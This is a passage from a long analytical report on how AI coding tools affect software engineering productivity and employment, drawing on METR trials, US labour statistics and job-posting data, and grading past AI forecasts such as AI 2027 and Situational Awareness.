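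Anthropic also reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean they did 45 times as much useful work. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Early in the year, Amodei had put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, although a few months before that he had said teams were roughly ten times as productive. Patel pointed out to him that compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, already write all of the final code, so lines of code are a poor measure of how much work is left for people.

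Another figure suggests that AI can write 90% of a company's code well before it does most of the work from start to finish. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). That work isn't the same as software engineering, so the figure can't settle Amodei's forecast from January, which has until January 2027 to come true.

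### Anthropic's code and everyone else's

In March 2025 Amodei said "the code", without limiting the forecast to his own company. If he meant all code, he missed by a wide margin. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but both figures are so far below 90% that even a large error wouldn't make the forecast correct. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks it as missed.

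Anthropic's later success doesn't change that grade, because few companies resemble Anthropic. Its engineers build the tool, can try new models before customers do, and have a business reason to use AI as much as possible. Suppose companies like it write 5% of the world's code and use AI for 90% of that code, while everyone else uses AI for 30% of theirs. AI would then write 33% of all code (0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 30%).

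One of Alexander's readers said that senior engineers at their company no longer wrote code by hand, and that an hour of planning and two hours of supervised AI work could replace a week of development. Another, who did knowledge work for a state agency, said nothing had changed there in 18 months.

### How much more software people would buy

Even a reliable figure for the share of all code that AI writes wouldn't be enough to predict what happens to jobs. If AI lets each engineer produce three times as much, a company can make the same amount of software with a third of its engineers, or keep them all and make three times as much. Its choice depends on how much demand grows when software gets cheaper.

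Economists measure this with the *elasticity* of demand, *e*. If *e* stays constant and the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level, customers buy *g*^*e* times as much. Now suppose AI makes each engineer *g* times as productive and companies pass the whole saving on to customers. Each engineer produces *g* times as much, so the number of engineers changes by a factor of

*g*^*e* / *g* = *g*^(*e* − 1).

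| Output per engineer | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 times | −20% | No change | +25% |
| 3 times | −42% | No change | +73% |
| 10 times | −68% | No change | +216% |

People often call growth like that in the last column the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. Elasticity probably differs between kinds of software. A company might commission ten times as many small internal tools if each cost a tenth as much, but it would probably not need more payroll systems.

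The table is too optimistic if engineers' pay is only part of the price. Suppose it makes up half, and the other half covers servers, sales and profit, which stay the same. Tripling productivity then lowers the price by a third instead of two thirds. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy only 1.84 times as much software, and employment falls by 39%. Employment holds steady only if the elasticity is about 2.7. Demand would also grow less if companies kept the savings as profit or if AI were expensive to use.

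### The rest of an engineer's job

AI that writes code ten times faster doesn't make engineers ten times as productive, because they also spend time in meetings, on design and on checking other people's work. If coding takes a share *f* of their time and becomes *s* times faster, their total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes ten times faster, the engineer produces 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56 times as much, an increase of about 56%. If coding takes only 20% of the engineer's time, the increase is 22%.

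The same formula helps interpret Amodei's 90%. If AI writes 90% of the code and that share takes no human time, engineers have a tenth of the coding left, which is the same as coding ten times faster. In practice, they have to review what AI writes. The reader at the company where senior engineers had stopped writing code said everyone there now spent about a third of their time on review.

Redwood guessed that AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code would make engineers less than twice as productive. It reasoned that AI also makes it easy to produce low-value code, which raises AI's share without adding much useful output. One commenter doubted this, because good companies check what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain is possible only if engineers used to spend at least three quarters of their time coding, or if AI also speeds up their other work.

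These bottlenecks limit losses as well as gains. If each engineer produces 1.56 times as much, employment falls by 20% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 25% with an elasticity of 1.5. Both changes would be large, but even the 20% fall would not come close to ending the occupation.

### When AI can do the remaining tasks

The demand and bottleneck arguments both assume that new software will keep needing human work. *Software Engineers Are Not Horses* (2026) defends that assumption with historical examples. People expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers and software that searches legal documents to eliminate paralegals, but both occupations grew. Spreadsheets ended manual bookkeeping, but the number of accountants rose sharply.

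In each case, though, the machine took over part of the job and people kept the rest. Todd also used the bank example in his career advice, but he added that employment grew only until online banking automated much more of the work. Similarly, a person working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone, until the programs became so strong that the person added nothing.

Goedecke (2026), in *I don't know if my job will still exist in ten years*, applies this to programming. He is a staff engineer, a senior role that already mostly involves directing other people's work. Some colleagues expect to always have a job cleaning up code written by AI. He thinks that would require AI to stop improving at a point where it can write code but not maintain it, and he sees no sign of that happening. For about a year, he asked an AI agent nearly every question he had about his company's code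 while looking for the answer himself. The agents went from "hopeless" to usually faster than he was. One engineer's experience can't show how well AI performs across the industry, but he is right that extra demand won't help engineers if AI can meet it alone.

If cheap AI made people buy 100 times as much software but only one project in 1,000 still needed an engineer, engineering employment would fall by 90%.

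Employment could also fall suddenly. If AI does 90% of each engineer's work and people have to do the rest, each engineer can produce ten times as much, and with an elasticity of 1.5 employment more than triples. If AI then learns to do the last 10% more cheaply than people can, employment in the same model falls to zero. Job growth while people still do part of the work is therefore weak evidence that jobs will remain once AI can do all of it. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, might not reach that point, because people might still choose what to build.

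Some human work might survive even then. Customers or regulators may insist that a person be accountable for failures. Amodei also mentioned comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave some work to people even if AI is better at everything, as long as the supply of AI is limited and it can be used for more valuable work. That could keep people employed, but not necessarily as software engineers or at today's wages.

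### How long employers would take

Companies take time to adopt a machine that can do their workers' jobs. Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt Claude Code months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to introduce it to thousands of developers. He expected AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within a few years, but thought it might take another one to five years for that AI to bring in trillions of dollars.

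Alexander allows for a longer delay. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. One of his readers multiplied the 25% chance of such AI by 2027 by the 25% chance of a short gap and got 1 in 16, or about 6%, for AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs by 2030. The figure based on Alexander's numbers would be somewhat higher, because AI that arrived in 2028 could also spread within two years, but still much lower than the 25% chance that such AI exists by 2027.

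Delays also affect who loses work first. Another reader's company had stopped hiring junior engineers but would probably keep the ones it had, because firing people is unpleasant. Goedecke also expects junior and mid-level engineers to suffer before senior ones. He thinks that if companies stop hiring too early, experienced engineers could even become more valuable for a while, because nobody would be training their successors. *Software Engineers Are Not Horses* also predicts a shortage of senior engineers, but expects higher pay for them to correct it.

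If AI replaced half of software jobs at a steady pace over ten years, employment would shrink by about 7% a year. An ordinary recession could cause or hide a fall of that size in any single year. The pace might also be uneven. One of Alexander's readers expects companies to put off the change until a recession forces them to cut costs, then replace many workers at once and not rehire them when sales recover.

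## What do the data show about programmers' productivity and employment?

Controlled trials have so far found that AI makes experienced programmers slightly faster at best. But the newest trial tested tools that are now about a year old, and it missed much of the work where AI helps most. The number of software developers in the US was still growing in 2025, though young people are finding it much harder to get hired in the occupations most exposed to AI.

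### METR's first trial

In early 2025 METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, tested whether AI tools save programmers time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour to do tasks they had chosen from their own projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

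Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

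Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

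Programmers who are new to a project, or starting one from scratch, might benefit much more. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut their time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. An earlier trial that Becker and colleagues cite found a 56% speed-up, but its task was to build a very basic web server, and the AI's training data probably included many examples of that.

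### The second trial

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work on a task while the developer does something else. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. METR cut pay to $50 an hour.

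This time AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. The table converts these results into coding uplift, which is 1/(1 + *c*) when AI changes the time per task by a fraction *c*.

| | Change in time per task | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, developers' forecast | −24% | – | 1.32x |
| First trial, developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | – | 1.25x |
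| First trial, measured | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so chance could explain either time saving. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher, because AI's popularity distorted the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

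Holding back even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10%, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. The work takes 40 hours without AI and 20 with it, a 2x uplift. If the developer leaves out the long task, METR measures 20 hours without AI and 18 with it, only a 1.11x uplift.

METR thought only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error. The lower pay probably put some people off too. Developers who used several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" about how much AI's benefit had grown since the first trial. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, as well as tests that give everyone the same tasks.

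The trial is also out of date. AI time horizons have doubled about three times since late 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the tools programmers use now.

### Why staff surveys give much higher numbers

In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own coding uplift at about 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. The 4x figure is a geometric mean, a kind of average that a few huge answers don't affect much.

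Some of the difference between the surveys and the trials probably comes from people misjudging their own speed. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had given them an uplift of 1.25x, but the measured figure was 0.84x, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true uplift in April was about 2.7x. This correction is crude, and it would turn the staff's earlier estimate of 1.25x into a slowdown. The surveys therefore make it hard to tell how fast uplift is growing, although the AI Futures Project used that growth to help forecast when its Automated Coder would arrive.

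The trials and surveys also measure different things. METR measured how long developers took to finish tasks they had already planned to do. Someone who supervises four agents at once might finish far more work in a week even if each task takes as long as before. A survey can capture that gain, but it can also count work of little value. If AI builds a tool in one hour that would otherwise have taken ten, the programmer may report a tenfold speed-up, even if nobody would have thought it worth ten hours. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, yet they took longer to finish.

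Anthropic's staff also differ from most programmers because they build the tools they use. Kokotajlo assumes an uplift of 2x for August 2026, which is between the results of the trials and the survey. That is a reasonable guess, but no experiment has directly measured it.

Even if AI really made coding four times as fast, an engineer who spends 40% of the week coding would be only about 1.43 times as productive overall, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before (Amdahl's law).

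### The number of developers is still growing

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 software developers in 2025. That was 1.4% more than the 2024 figure of 1,693,800 in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

Some of that growth could come from new job titles. Official statistics distinguish software developers, who also design software and work out what customers need, from computer programmers, who mostly write code. The number of programmers is falling. The table combines them with the two most closely related occupations, with 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics figures as the baseline.

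| US occupation | May 2022 | 2025 | Projected for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 |
| Software testers | 196,420 | 187,600 | 198,200 |
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 110,800 | 102,700 |
| Web developers | 88,620 | 87,400 | 90,600 |
| Total | 1,952,570 | 2,103,600 | 2,284,100 |

The 2022 figures leave out self-employed people, so the table slightly exaggerates the growth since then. The number of developers rose by about 183,000 while the number of programmers fell by about 22,000, so programmers retitled as developers can account for only a small part of the increase.

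*The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) also reports that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. Their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000.

The projections for 2035 are much weaker evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 therefore has no reason to accept these projections. Even so, the Bureau's projected growth in developer employment has fallen from 17.9% for 2023–33 to 15.8% for 2024–34 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), and most recently to 10.2% for 2025–35.

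### Job postings are recovering from a deep fall

Data on job postings are more recent than the official employment counts, but they measure how many people employers say they want to hire, not how many have jobs. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, US postings for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%.

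The rise in developer job postings began around the time Anthropic released Claude Code. If agents were quickly replacing developers, postings would probably have fallen instead. The timing doesn't prove that AI increased demand, though, because postings had already fallen a long way and might have recovered without it.

Software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level and would have to rise another 38% to return to it, while postings for all jobs had roughly recovered. One could therefore accurately say that demand for developers has grown by almost 15% or that it has fallen by more than a quarter, depending on the starting date.

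The recovery isn't universal either, since software's share of job postings had risen in most of the large economies that Indeed Hiring Lab analysed, but not in Germany or France. *IT-Arbeitsmarkt November 2026* (Richter, 2026) reports that 101,561 people in Germany were looking for IT work that month, the most since 2012. The number of unemployed IT workers, however, fell slightly.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

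The most detailed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the US payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment for all ages grew about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations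 and 6% overall.

The 19% figure covers many occupations, including customer service, not just programmers, and hardly changes if computer occupations are left out. Sivan quotes the study's first version, which found a 20% fall for software developers aged 22–25 between October 2022 and July 2025. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) also reported a 20% fall, which may be the same, older figure.

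ADP's customers may not represent the whole country, because the sample has too many large companies and too many workers in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a national government survey, young workers' employment grew only 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The true difference could have been zero. In ADP's data, the gap over about the same period was 13.2 points. The national survey data end in 2024, so they can't show whether the gap has widened since.

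Other studies have found little effect from AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise three of them:

- Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI.
- Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the US, grouped by exposure to AI, had stayed broadly stable.
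- Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

The Danish result is the hardest to explain for anyone who blames AI, because if AI were the cause, the companies using it should be the ones hiring fewer young people. But the comparison is imperfect, since a company might stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, and fast-growing companies might both adopt AI and hire more people.

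### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and offshoring

Several things besides AI could have reduced hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, which made it more expensive for technology companies to borrow and expand. Many had also hired heavily during the pandemic. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, no other industry hired as frantically in 2022 or cut back as sharply afterwards. CIO Dive reports that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributes part of the weakness in tech hiring to earlier overstaffing.

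These explanations fit the fall in software postings well. Postings in occupations exposed to AI started falling before ChatGPT's release, and AI in 2022 could do little of a developer's job.

They explain the gap among young workers less convincingly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how much of the gap remained after accounting for other differences between occupations. The table compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth, so its first figure differs slightly from the 19%.

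| Accounting for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

*Interest rates* make almost no difference to the gap. Occupations sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. But the measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on software companies.

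*Pandemic over-hiring* explains much more. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the remaining 17 or so left relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, and most of that further decline came after November 2022.

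*Tax* is harder to rule out for software. From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. A start-up that spent all its income on developers could owe tax on a profit it didn't have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against this explanation because the gap remains when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations. That shows the tax rule can't explain the gap across all exposed occupations, but the rule could still have reduced hiring of developers.

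*Offshoring* should increase demand for programmers in the countries that receive the work. But *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (IANS, 2026) reports that technology hiring in India had weakened too, with postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support down 24%. Those aren't mainly programming jobs, so this is only weak evidence against offshoring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap in occupations that people can't do remotely, which would be harder to move abroad.

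Education is the strongest rival explanation. Accounting for it halves the gap, and with all three factors included, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates may have fallen for some other reason. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so accounting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

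One pattern does point to AI. Using data on how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but not in the same way where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Interest rates and tax rules would not obviously produce that difference. AI has probably reduced junior hiring, but nobody knows by how much, and the researchers say they have not shown that AI caused the decline.

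### Fewer junior hires, not yet fewer jobs

Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. In the ADP data, young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, but companies hired fewer of them. S&P Global (2025) quotes a Federal Reserve report in which a few firms said AI had replaced entry-level positions or made existing workers productive enough to limit new hiring.

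Senior developers are doing better. Indeed Hiring Lab found that they accounted for 71% of the increase in US software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Across all US occupations, postings for senior jobs had risen 19.2% since January 2025, while those for junior and mid-level jobs had each fallen about 4%, according to 东方财富网's *美国职位发布数量回升 劳动力市场重现活跃迹象* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study by Indeed and the job site Glassdoor.

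A sharp fall in junior employment has only a small immediate effect on the size of an occupation. If developers aged 22–25 make up a tenth of the profession and their number falls by 20%, total employment falls by 2%. Modest growth among older developers would offset that loss.

Hiring fewer new programmers shrinks the occupation slowly. If careers last 40 years and each year's group of entrants is 20% smaller than it used to be, the occupation shrinks by about 0.5% a year, or 5% after ten years. That would be very bad for new graduates, but software engineering would be far from disappearing as a job.

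### What the end of the occupation would look like

Amodei has said that demand for software engineers will eventually fall by 90%, which is a reasonable threshold for calling the occupation nearly gone. The fall should be measured across all software occupations together, so that a change of job title doesn't count as a lost job. It should also be much larger than any fall in other jobs, because a recession could reduce hiring everywhere. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) shows that the wider US job market was already weak in late 2026, although unemployment was only 4%.

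A 90% fall in employment across the four occupations in the earlier table would leave about 210,000 of 2.1 million jobs. For that to happen by 2035, employment would have to shrink by about 21% every year from 2025. Halving employment by 2035 would take a fall of almost 7% a year, with about 140,000 jobs lost in the first year. The official count of developers was still rising in 2025.

Computer programmers offer a precedent for a slower decline. Fortune (2025), using a broader count than the official one above, reported that their number peaked at over 700,000 during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s and had since fallen by about half. That is a fall of roughly 3% a year, and much of the work moved to software developers, whose numbers grew.

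Companies would probably dismiss experienced engineers and advertise fewer senior jobs before programming disappeared as an occupation. By mid-2026, broad US data showed neither. There is at least one warning sign, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in AI-exposed jobs in California.

Most of these data would not yet show a sudden fall in software jobs in late 2026. The ADP records and Indeed's software postings end in June, and the latest official count of developers is for 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported on the May 2025 employment figures a year later. On the same schedule, the May 2026 figures will appear in spring 2027, and the first official count to reflect any effect of agents released after May 2026 will appear in spring 2028.

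## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

Since 2022, forecasts of AI test scores and revenue have mostly been too low. Predictions that AI would replace a profession or surpass people altogether by a stated year have mostly set the date too early. Nobody can yet score the forecasts that put AGI between about 2028 and 2035.

### Todd's 18 months

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts less so. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the company heads expected in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code fits the slow end of that range, if one counts only Anthropic's code.

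Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The table includes two tests. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
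| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Todd: 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track in October |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
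| Leading AI companies' revenue | Todd: $225 billion by end of 2026 | Possibly lower |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Others expected programming to take years longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only a quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

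Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a wider gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas.

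Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores, treating a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to 20% is the closer equivalent.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% over 2025. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) therefore grew about 34-fold. If they had kept growing at that rate, the score in September 2026 would have been about 91%, close to the real 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had raised the score to 24% just as the forecasting began, and the same method starting from 24% predicts only 55%. Extrapolation works well here only with the right starting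 point, which is much easier to choose afterwards.

Todd had taken part in the debate he was assessing. Critics had said his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 repeated company hype, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious helps his case. But he published his own misses, and the panel's answers were on record beforehand. His verdict on company leaders is less reliable, because it depends on which of their many remarks one counts as forecasts. He and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

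### Earlier forecasts

The same pattern appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts predicted threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Four of those 38 were about AI, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

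| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts were better for all four outcomes, but still not good. All four resulted largely from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did not underestimate technology in general, since both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

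Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. That slightly favours people who forecast AI from trend lines. But the rule did well partly because many of the questions, unlike questions about AGI, were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

Before 2022 the errors were smaller and less one-sided. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that they had neither overestimated nor underestimated progress by much. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected *too much* progress. People who now adjust every AI forecast towards faster progress are therefore relying on a few unusual years.

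Forecasters who shared many effective altruists' views did fairly well in 2025. Epoch AI scored 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. They predicted 88% on a programming test, where the result was 81%, and 62% on a hacking test, where it was 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share.

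### *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that events are moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The race between American companies was closer than predicted, with the leader up to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

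The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged across categories to keep those seven from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%. One critic pointed out that coding uplift, which is closer to useful work than data centre construction, stood at only 17% of the prediction. Someone replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company at that date.

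In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from its having dropped some old predictions, including the programming scores for mid-2025. The group called its prediction about public attention its biggest error, since the survey it used showed no increase in concern about AI, but it suspected that it had picked a poor measure. In the scenario, China's government also merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and gave them priority for chips, but the group saw no sign that this had happened.

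Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Tadepalli doubts that AI contributed so much. His own earlier explanation had assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast, but he calculated that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models instead of using an older one, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. *AI 2027* is therefore too slow on revenue, too fast on politics, and either too fast or too slow on AI research, depending on whose measurements one accepts.

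In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, an EA Forum user graded eight of the essays' predictions.

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates across knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
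| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track |
| Open models fade and the US keeps a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| Intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early to grade |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early to grade |

The first grade is generous because it relies largely on benchmarks, which overstate how much real work AI can do. The forecast that clearly failed matters for policy, because Aschenbrenner wanted the US to guard its AI secrets to stay ahead, but Chinese companies were releasing open models only three to six months behind the best American ones. A commenter objected that open models were still too far behind to make the race less urgent. The grader conceded that "fading" and "no lasting lead" are different claims,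 and promised to reconsider the verdict if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two generations of models.

The grader also thought revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's rough projection of about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure by July, though neither had reached it alone.

The grader used Claude for much of the research and drafting and runs a website that tracks the grades. The grades are best read as one person's judgment, but the grader said in advance what would change them, which most forecasters don't do.

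### Cotra's corrections

Ajeya Cotra has repeatedly revised her forecasts toward faster AI progress. Her median for transformative AI was about 2050 in 2020 and about 2040 two years later. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a probable range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

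Her first forecast now looks better than the correction. In November METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Getting from 27 to 100 hours takes 1.9 doublings, or about seven months at the latest pace. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison isn't exact, and companies may have stronger unreleased models. She may have overreacted to a single result, since the estimate that impressed her had a range from 5 to 66 hours.

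In August she scored ten other predictions in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models. She had chosen five areas and named two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks.

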